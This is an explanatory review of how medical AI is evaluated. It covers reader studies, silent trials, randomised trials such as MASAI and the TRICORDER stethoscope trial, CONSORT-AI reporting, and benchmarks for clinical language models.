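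A model can outperform clinicians without improving their work. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (July 2025) tested a model that screens children's abdominal X-rays for a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Three radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
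| The same radiologists with the model | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The model found far more cases than the radiologists did, but it didn't help them find more. They seem to have used it to dismiss their own false alarms and to have ignored it when it flagged something they could not see. About four-fifths of the gain in specificity came from one radiologist, who had wrongly flagged 45% of the healthy children when working alone. Only three radiologists took part, so another group might well have used the model differently.

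The average effect of assistance is more favourable. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without a model. With a model, sensitivity rose from 0.67 to 0.79 and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026). An improvement in both is good evidence that the models added information, because readers who had only become more willing to call a scan abnormal would have gained sensitivity and lost specificity. But there were concerns about bias in half of the studies, and many used enriched case sets, so the benefit in a clinic could be quite different.

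### What reviews of these comparisons found

Liu and colleagues published the first widely cited review of such comparisons in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2019. They searched about 20,500 articles and, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology*, found fewer than 1% sufficiently robust in design and reporting. Only 25 studies tested a model on outside data, and 14 of those compared it with clinicians on the same cases. In those 14, the models had an average sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 93%, compared with 86% and 91% for the clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *Lancet: Many AI studies lack quality and depth* (2019) reports that few studies were prospective and that only four gave clinicians the extra information they would have had in practice. The finding that models matched clinicians therefore applied mainly to clinicians working from images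 alone.

Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies published up to June 2019, 58 of which were at high risk of bias. Nine were prospective, and six of those tested the model in a working clinic. Thirty-five studies validated the model on a separate dataset, which differed only in time period in 11 of them and came from another region in the other 24 (30% of all 81). The median study compared the model with four experts, so one unusually good or bad reader could change the result.

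The papers' claims went well beyond this evidence. Sixty-one of the 81 abstracts described the model as at least as good as clinicians. Twenty-three of those called it superior, and none of the 23 mentioned that prospective trials were still necessary. Seven papers suggested that doctors could start using the model, although only two of those models had been tested prospectively in a real clinic.

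The most recent review of the same kind, by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, came out in November 2026 and covers 21 radiology studies published since 2019. Eleven compared a model with human readers, six compared readers with and without a model, and four did both. Models alone had high sensitivity for fractures and some chest findings but did worse on subtle findings and poor-quality images. Assistance from a model improved readers' performance more consistently, especially that of less experienced readers. None of the studies measured patient outcomes.

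Three of the 21 studies in the newer review were prospective (14%), compared with nine of 81 (11%) in the earlier one. That suggests little progress, but the newer review is too small to measure a trend. The reviewers could not obtain 23 of the 96 reports they wanted to read. They also restricted their PubMed search to clinical trials, which probably excluded many retrospective reader studies, so the true share of prospective studies may be lower.

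Cancer researchers appear to compare models with clinicians often once the models have passed an external test. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (February 2025) found that researchers had compared 40 of 56 such models (71%) with clinicians. Studies used an average of 12 clinicians per model, but the number ranged from 1 to 109, so a few large studies may have raised the average considerably. The review selected models for which researchers had assessed clinical usefulness, so the 71% does not apply to cancer models in general.

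The comparison is much rarer in eye care, although that field has produced many imaging models. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 270 studies published between 2016 and August 2026.

| Feature | Studies out of 270 |
|---|---|
| Any external validation | 130 (48%) |
| External validation on a separate clinical population, at another site or in live care | 95 (35%) |
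| Direct comparison with clinicians, a conventional method or standard care | 49 (18%) |
| Effects on efficiency or workflow | 26 (10%) |
| Safety or potential harm | 2 (1%) |

The 18% is low partly because Alharbi and colleagues used a strict definition. They excluded studies in which ophthalmologists only supplied the correct answers, because those studies hadn't measured how well ophthalmologists themselves performed. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues included such studies. The 48% for external validation includes tests that only moved a model from one public dataset to another, so the 35% is closer to what a hospital would want to know. Even 35% is higher than the rates for most fields covered earlier. But reuse of data may reduce the value of external validation, since 45 of the 270 studies mentioned at least one of ten popular datasets.

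### How a silent trial works

Reader studies use cases that someone has already collected and cleaned. A silent trial, which some hospitals call shadow mode, uses whatever the hospital's systems deliver. It has five steps:

1. Fix the model. The team freezes its weights, inputs and alert threshold, and writes down how well it must perform before the hospital will switch it on.
2. Connect the data feed. The model receives live records or images through the same software that would supply it in routine use.
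3. Log every prediction, with the time, the inputs and any failure to produce a result. The clinicians treating the patients see none of this.
4. Wait for the outcomes, which may take hours for a bleed on a scan or months for a readmission.
5. Compare the logged predictions with the outcomes, and the results with the standard set in step 1.

Suppose a hospital admits 50 patients a day, of whom two develop sepsis. It decides that a warning model must catch at least 70% of cases, and that at least one alert in five must be right. If the model catches about 80%, the team needs around 200 sepsis cases for a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so the trial has to run for about 100 days. A result of 80% would then be above the 70% standard even after allowing for the margin of error. Setting the standard beforehand matters because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept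 62% afterwards.

Other results are worth checking besides sensitivity and predictive value. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (November 2026) recommends measuring discrimination, calibration, net benefit, how often alerts would fire, and performance in subgroups. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends tracking changes in treatment, because if a doctor switches a patient's drug partway through, the patient's outcome is no longer a clean test of the original prediction.

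### Faults that stored data hide

Late inputs are one example. A nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory returns the result at 9:30. Many databases store the result under the time of the draw, so a model tested on old records appears to give its warning at 8:00. In live use it cannot give the warning before 9:30, which is useless if the doctor started antibiotics at 9:00. The AUROC on the stored records doesn't account for this delay, so it could still be excellent.

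Missing inputs can reduce a model's performance as much. Suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases when it has every test result and 50% when one particular result is missing. Developers who dropped incomplete records would report a sensitivity of 80%. If that result is missing for 30% of the patients who develop sepsis, sensitivity in live use will be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%.

A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would face. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (September 2026) lists alert volume and processing delays among the problems that can make a model impractical even if it transfers well to a new hospital. A model that scores 500 inpatients every hour makes 12,000 predictions a day. If it wrongly raises an alert on 1% of the predictions for patients without sepsis, it produces nearly 120 false alerts a day. The test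 of the second Epic sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals was silent in this sense, and one of its main findings was the large number of false alerts for each true one.

If clinicians act on a correct warning and prevent the predicted event, the warning looks like a false alarm. Running a model silently also avoids this problem, because clinicians cannot see its output and so it does not affect outcomes.

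### Results from silent trials

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial.

The researchers found three reasons: the infants' ages were distributed differently from those in the development data, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images now arrived in a different format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets. The second round matters as much as the first, because a team that uses silent-trial results to repair a model can no longer use those results to test it. The paper's abstract does not report how much each difference contributed, but a hospital could easily change its image format without telling anyone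 who works on the model.

If the hospital had gone straight from the 0.90 result to live use, doctors would have received useless predictions. External validation on stored images might have revealed the differences in age and kidney side, but perhaps not the format problem, since researchers usually convert stored images before testing.

Other hospitals have used silent running for different purposes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a test of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them with the actual stays. They grouped the results by month, which can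 show whether performance is getting worse. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), an NHS team ran chest X-ray software silently and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents.

Tikhomirov, McCradden and colleagues published a scoping review of silent trials in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (July 2026), the review found that researchers use many different names for these trials, report them in very different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. The variety of names makes the studies hard to find, so any estimate of how often hospitals run silent trials is probably too low. Hospitals also have little reason to publish a silent trial that led them to reject a product.

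The review is part of Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance for silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's case for testing AI in the place where clinicians will use it. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden says the group would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The kidney model is evidence for requiring them when software depends on local data feeds. Small hospitals would find the requirement hardest to meet. One with a tenth of the admissions in the sepsis example would need 1,000 days to collect 200 cases, so it would have to pool results with similar hospitals or accept a much wider margin of error.

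### Where silence gets in the way

A silent trial relies on the tests and diagnoses made in ordinary care, which can be incomplete. If a model flags a patient whom the doctors consider well, nobody orders the test that would show whether the model was right, as with the men who had no biopsies, and the prediction usually counts as a false alarm. Reviewers can recheck the records of a sample of flagged patients, but some diseases don't appear there until much later.

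Hiding the output can also raise ethical problems. The NHS team reviewed its results afterwards using anonymised data, which protects privacy but could make it hard to recall a patient whose cancer only the software had detected. A hospital can reduce this risk by having someone outside the treating team check urgent findings during the trial. If that person recalls a patient, the model has affected the patient's care and the trial is no longer completely silent.

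A silent trial also cannot measure anything that depends on clinicians seeing the output, such as time saved or decisions changed. If a hospital had silently run the model for bowel blockages, it might have measured a sensitivity of about 82% and expected to catch many more cases. It would not have learned that radiologists who saw the model's answers still missed half of the cases.

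## Randomised trials

Unlike a silent trial, a randomised trial can show whether patients do better when clinicians see a model's output. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with the model or ordinary care, then compare the two groups. If doctors chose instead, they might use the model mainly on patients who already looked ill, and those patients would get more diagnoses whether or not the model helped. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody has recorded.

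### Patients, clinicians or whole clinics

Randomising individual patients usually yields the most information for a given number of people. It suits software that a hospital can apply to one patient and not to the next. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomised 105,934 women, and radiologists read the mammograms of about half of them with AI support (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

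Researchers can also randomise clinicians, usually to learn how well they perform a task. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) includes a US trial in which 38 health professionals captured five standard ultrasound views of the heart. They took a median of 151 seconds with an AI-equipped device and 267 seconds without AI.

Randomising individual patients works badly when the control group also gets some of the tool's benefit, which trialists call contamination. A GP with an AI stethoscope may use it on control patients too, or may get better at spotting heart failure after seeing what the device flags. Suppose the device raises detection from 50% to 60%, but a quarter of the control patients also get it. Detection in the control group rises to 52.5%, so the measured gain is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10. Recruiting more patients would not correct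 this error. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised 205 UK general practices, so each practice either had the device or did not.

Randomising clinics requires more patients, because people at the same clinic tend to resemble each other and see the same doctors. Statisticians multiply the sample size by

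1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clinics. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. A trial of 10,000 patients in 100 clinics then gives about as much information as one that randomises 3,400 patients individually. This cost may explain why clinic-level trials are less common. Of the 27 trials in Ong's review that ran two groups side by side, 22 randomised individuals and five randomised clusters such as clinics or hospitals.

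### Why accuracy need not become benefit

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and a tool could find 20% of them whom doctors would otherwise miss.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Extra patients the tool could find | 200 |
| Clinicians use the tool half the time | 100 |
| They act on the result half the time | 50 |
| Treatment prevents one event for every ten patients treated | 5 events prevented |

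Getting clinicians to use the original tool every time would prevent ten events, while a more accurate tool that could find 25% more patients would prevent about six. Reader studies and external validation measure only the first row of the table.

The same arithmetic explains why most trials measure patients' care instead of their health. If doctors find half of the ill patients without the tool, they find 60% with it at this level of use. A trial needs fewer than 400 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 20% of the ill patients would have a heart attack or other event without the tool, the tool lowers that figure to 19.5%. A trial needs about 100,000 ill patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that change.

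### What CONSORT-AI asks authors to report

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items for trials of AI. They surveyed 103 experts and others with an interest in such trials, then held a meeting of 31 people, who kept an item only if at least 80% of them voted for it.

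Several items cover the type of model, which version the researchers used, whether the version changed during the trial and whether other people can get access to the software. Authors should also state how they obtained the model's inputs, what quality the inputs had to meet and what happened when an input was poor or missing. The handling of poor or missing inputs can affect the result. If researchers drop patients with blurred scans from the AI group after randomisation but keep such patients in the control group, the two groups are no longer comparable.

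Under CONSORT-AI, authors should also describe the skill needed to use the software, the output users see and how that output contributed to decisions. They should analyse the software's errors or explain why they did not.

Reviewers disagree about how well trial reports follow the CONSORT-AI checklist. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, checked 65 trials and found that the median report met 86% of the 14 items. Ong and colleagues found a median of 57% in cardiovascular trials. Both teams counted items that did not apply as met, so that rule doesn't explain the gap. Ong's team may have graded more strictly. Martindale and colleagues found that 89% of reports identified the intervention as AI and named the type of model, while Ong and colleagues list failure to name the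 model type among the most common faults.

The most troubling omission is the version number, which only 20% of the reports in Martindale's review stated. Without it, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one that researchers tested. 42% of the reports said whether and how others could get access to the tool or its code. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, which covers language models among other tools, found that 36.5% of trial reports included an error analysis and that none described how the researchers handled poor-quality inputs.

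### Mostly positive results

The best-known review of AI trials, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. Seventy of them (81%) had a favourable result on their main measure, with 65 showing an improvement and five showing that AI was not meaningfully worse.

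In 46 of the trials (54%), the main measure concerned diagnosis, such as how many growths doctors found during a colonoscopy. Thirty-seven trials were in gastroenterology, and four groups ran 24 of those. Most trials (63%) took place at a single centre, and the median number of patients analysed was 359. AI did not reliably save time. Among the 52 trials that measured time, work got faster in 18, got slower in 13 and did not change significantly in 21.

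Other reviews report similar success rates. According to *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2022 review by Lam and colleagues found positive results in 77% of 39 trials, with only 21% at low risk of bias. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) counted 40 positive trials out of 54 (74%), nine neutral, four mixed and one negative. Their count may be too favourable, because they relied partly on how the trialists interpreted their results. In 12 of the 54 trials, the comparison group got no intervention or was on a waiting list, which is easier to beat than good ordinary care. They also class diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a "clinical" benefit does not necessarily mean that anyone's health improved.

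Han and colleagues suspected publication bias, and a success rate of about three in four is high enough to justify some doubt. But many of these trials measured outcomes close to the software's immediate task. A program that draws a box around a growth should make growths easier to find, so positive results on such measures are plausible even if few failed trials went unpublished.

### Trials in cardiovascular care

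Ong and colleagues published the most detailed recent review in August 2026. They searched for trials up to April 2026, screened 9,811 records and included 31 trials, 28 of them published since 2021. Eighteen trials ran at more than one centre. Twenty-two (71%) reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but two of those were designed only to show that AI was no worse than the usual method.

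Seven trials (23%) were at low risk of bias, 15 raised some concerns and nine were at high risk. These ratings used Cochrane's tool for trials, not PROBAST. The main problem was that clinicians and patients usually knew who had the AI. A doctor who has just received a new device may look harder for heart failure, and someone who knows which group a patient is in may judge a borderline scan differently. Blinding is sometimes possible, as in a US trial of 3,035 patients that compared AI with sonographers in the first assessment of heart function. Researchers could also give the control group sham software that looks the same but provides no useful advice. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes*, which covers another 2026 review of heart trials, reports that many trials lacked such a control.

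Eleven of the 31 trials had results similar enough to combine.

| Outcome and type of AI | Trials | Pooled result (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events, image-based decision support | 3 | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) | Low |
| Systolic blood pressure, phone apps | 3 | 3.2 mmHg lower (5.5 to 0.9 lower) | Low |
| Diastolic blood pressure, phone apps | 3 | 1.3 mmHg lower (4.0 lower to 1.4 higher) | Low |
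| Body mass index, phone apps | 2 | 0.02 higher (0.52 lower to 0.57 higher) | Low |
| New heart failure diagnoses, AI reading of heart tracings | 4 | Risk ratio 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) | Low |
| New atrial fibrillation diagnoses | 2 | Risk ratio 1.27 (0.49 to 3.28) | Very low |
| Use of heart ultrasound, AI reading of heart tracings | 2 | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) | Very low |

The first row matters most to patients. Major events such as heart attacks and deaths affected 3.2% of patients in the AI groups and 4.3% in the control groups, or about 11 fewer per 1,000. Ong and colleagues warn that the result stops being statistically significant if any one of the three trials is left out. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because almost any result would lose significance if a trial were removed under their method, which multiplies the standard error by 4.3 for three trials and 12.7 for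 two, instead of the usual 1.96.

The three trials also tested different things, which is a better reason for caution. Two used software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. The third tested a decision-support system for stroke patients in Chinese hospitals and included about 93% of the patients in the three trials. It found a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) for new vascular events over three months, meaning that they occurred at about three-quarters of the rate in the control group. The pooled figure is therefore mostly evidence about one system for stroke care, and provides little evidence about image-reading software in general.

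Only three of the 31 trials had a patient outcome, such as death or a new vascular event, as their main measure, and all three found better results with AI. One was the Chinese stroke trial. Another involved 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan and tested alerts sent to doctors by software that read heart tracings. The death rate over 90 days was 17% lower with the alerts (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99), though the upper limit of 0.99 means the effect could be negligible. The third found fewer recurrences of an irregular heartbeat when AI guided the procedure to treat it. These results are good evidence that AI can improve health in particular uses.

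One trial, of AI stethoscopes in UK general practice, supplied 1,553,175 (92%) of the review's 1,685,717 patients, so the total gives a misleading impression of how much evidence there is. The median trial had 455 patients. Including the stethoscope trial lowers the pooled risk ratio for heart failure from 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85) to 1.22. Ong's summary table lists the 1.36 next to patient counts that include the stethoscope trial, and those raw counts show slightly fewer diagnoses with AI.

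### An AI stethoscope that clinics seldom used

The stethoscope in Kelshiker's trial records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then check these recordings for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation or valve disease. An earlier study found 91% sensitivity and 80% specificity for heart failure, according to Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*.

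Between October 2023 and May 2024, researchers randomly assigned 96 practices with 701,933 patients to receive an AI-enabled stethoscope and training, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to carry on as usual. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians use the stethoscope at their own discretion. The main measure was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in NHS records.

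After 12 months, the rate of new diagnoses was no higher in the practices with the device (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device also did not change how many patients were diagnosed in the community instead of in hospital. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new cases with the device and 1,984 without it. Dividing these counts by the number of patients gives a lower ratio of 0.82, so the published ratio presumably adjusts for differences between the practices.

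The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each over the year. They examined at most 1.8% of the patients registered at their practices. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. Pillay's *the algorithm is not enough* adds that five practices made 34% of the recordings. Clinicians had to enter results by hand because the device did not connect to their record system, and they ranked fixing this above being paid to use it.

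Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients at the control practices. The examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of the others (1.28 to 4.26). News outlets had reported this finding from a conference in August 2025, months before the randomised result appeared. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) points out that this comparison is no longer randomised and covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records. Doctors probably used the device when they already suspected heart trouble, and statistical matching may not fully correct for that.

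The randomised result is a reason to doubt that the effect is as large as 2.33-fold. Suppose the examined patients, who had symptoms, were five times as likely as the average patient to get a heart failure diagnosis anyway. They were 1.8% of patients, so they would account for about 9% of diagnoses. Multiplying their rate by 2.33 would raise total diagnoses by about 12%, or by 6% if half of the effect came too late to count. The upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of only 2%. Low use therefore explains much of the disappointing result, but probably not all of it, and the device may well increase diagnoses among examined patients by less than a factor of 2.33.

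More use would also have meant more false alarms. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. The earlier accuracy figures imply a similar rate, about two false alarms for every correct one, if one in ten examined patients has heart failure.

*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that an AI stethoscope did better in a trial of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria, where it doubled the detection of weak hearts. The Nigerian researchers tested the effect of screening women with the device. The UK researchers studied what happens when a health service distributes it, which is what an NHS manager needs to know when deciding whether to buy thousands of devices.

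### Mammograms and the cancers that screening misses

In MASAI, the software was part of the screening process, so clinicians did not have to remember to use it. It scored every mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the software marking suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

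The first planned analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

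The number of cancers found is still a process measure. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Screening missed these cancers, or they grew quickly afterwards.

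Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a preset margin, in this case 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 falls just within that margin. The trial therefore shows that AI support is an acceptable replacement for a second reader on most mammograms, but not that it reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

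Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers could know only about cancers that screening found and those that appeared later, so sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by the total of both kinds, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Finding a harmless cancer at screening therefore raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

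Screening with AI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still have saved some women from more advanced disease later. The European expert panel thinks so, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). But some small cancers that have not spread may grow slowly, so these figures don't rule out overdiagnosis. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, later screening rounds should find fewer of them in the women who were screened with AI.

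### Whether trials are too slow for software

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, and the manufacturer has since released version 2.1. Critics of trials argue that such results are out of date by the time they are published, and that hospitals that wait for them deny patients a better product.

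How much this matters depends on what the update changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The figures for interval cancers were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, the new version would therefore send more cancers to a second reader. A hospital would also need to check how many healthy women get the highest score, because that determines the workload. If both results are good, it seems reasonable to apply the trial's findings to the new version without another five-year trial.

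That shortcut depends on clinicians using the new version in the same way, and it requires a trial to start from. A test on stored data could not have predicted that most general practices would leave their stethoscopes unused. Han and colleagues suggest, however, that trials may not be the best way to measure the accuracy of software that reads still images. Researchers can have the software and a radiologist read the same scan, which removes any difference between patients. This method measures only accuracy, and it doesn't work for colonoscopy, because the doctor usually removes a growth on finding it.

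Other trial designs can save time or make a trial easier to accept. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the software, in random order. With 12 hospitals, two might start each month. A health service that has already decided to buy a product can use this design to measure its effect during the rollout. One such US trial, with 243 stroke patients, tested software that detects blocked arteries on scans and alerts the team by phone. The software cut the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by 11 minutes (4 to 18). But more hospitals have the software in later months of a stepped-wedge trial, so anything else that improves over the same period can look like an effect of the software. Analysts have to adjust for the date, which is harder if the software is updated halfway through.

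An adaptive trial follows rules, fixed in advance, for changing the trial as results arrive. Researchers might drop a version of the model that performs poorly or add a new one as an extra group. They need stricter statistical thresholds, because checking the results five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. The design also needs outcomes that arrive quickly. Deaths within 30 days would work for a sepsis model, but interval cancers need two years of follow-up, and the manufacturer might release several versions before the researchers had the results to choose between the first two.

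Registry-based trials save time by taking outcomes from records that the health service already keeps. The stethoscope trial worked in much this way, without recruiting patients one by one, and its results appeared a little over two years after the first practice joined. It followed 1.5 million people, too many for researchers to interview or examine. However, such trials miss anything that clinicians don't enter in the record, such as heart failure that a GP recognises but never codes.

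None of these designs fully handles software that keeps learning from new patients while in use. Liu and colleagues discussed such systems at length but left them out of CONSORT-AI because healthcare had no real examples in 2020. A trial of one would have to test the whole process, including how the system learns and who checks each change, because no single version would last long enough to test.

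## Testing large language models for clinical use

Large language models are the hardest kind of software for trials to keep up with. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes two free models released two months apart, GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. A patient who asked ChatGPT about a rash in April and again in June may have got answers from two different models. If a paper reports only that researchers tested "ChatGPT", readers can't know which model the results apply to.

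### Why the usual tests fit poorly

Language models usually answer in paragraphs, which are hard to grade automatically. Older grading software counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, but "sign of a fracture" and "no sign of a fracture" share nearly all their words and mean opposite things. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that such methods measure similarity of wording, not medical correctness.

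Held-out data is also hard to guarantee. Companies seldom publish a language model's full training data, so outsiders can't be sure that a test question is new to it. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it reproduces the correct answers to those. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%, or 76%. Researchers can avoid this by using unpublished cases, or cases published after the model's training data ends.

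The format of a question can also change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that AI often gives people with emergencies advice that is not urgent enough. It tested eleven model configurations and six question formats, and found that the original failure rate was not a stable property of the models. In one experiment, models scored 6.4 percentage points better in natural conversation than in a restrictive format. In another, they scored 3.1 points worse when the cases were rewritten as free text with the same information. The first experiment changed two things at once, which may explain the conflicting results.

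Chatbots can give different answers to an identically worded question because they usually choose their words partly at random. Careful testers therefore repeat each question and report how much the answers vary.

### Examination questions

Multiple-choice exams avoid the grading problem because each question has one correct option. MedQA, a widely used set, contains questions in the style of medical licensing exams. heise online's *Medicine* reports scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 94.2% for GPT-5.2 and 90.2% for Claude. Two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The test used 500 questions, so Claude answered three more correctly than OpenEvidence.

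These scores show that current models know a great deal of medicine. They provide little evidence about who would do better in a clinic, because exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, and patients do not. The scores are also so high that they do little to distinguish a good model from a better one.

### Simulated cases

In a written case, or vignette, the model reads a description of a patient and gives a diagnosis or a plan without being offered options. In more elaborate simulations, it must also ask for information and order tests. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that a Microsoft system that works through cases step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator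 Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost in a controlled simulation.

Such a test shows whether a model can reason from findings to a diagnosis and choose what to ask next. But a doctor has usually collected and organised the findings it uses, often after learning the diagnosis. In practice, patients forget to mention their medicines and test results go missing.

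Some cases may also be easier to guess than they look. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 the opening words of 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all published after its training data ended. Given about 40 words of a case, which typically had 1,080, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten for 42% of the cases. It ranked the correct diagnosis in the top three for 14% and first for 12%. Many papers give credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten, which evidently rewards broad guessing.

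The result was more extreme for questions about how to manage a patient. On four of five such questions, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks within about the first 40 words. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the questions themselves revealed key details, and that the marking schemes may reward good guesses.

### Scoring free text

Evaluators usually grade long answers with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. If a user describes crushing chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and take away 4 for suggesting an antacid first. An answer that recommends an ambulance but suggests an antacid first and does not ask about other symptoms would earn 1 point out of 8. With a rubric, graders look for the same things and can penalise a dangerous remark in an otherwise good answer.

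OpenAI's HealthBench combines realistic health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores on a harder set, HealthBench Professional.

| Source of the answers | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
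| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

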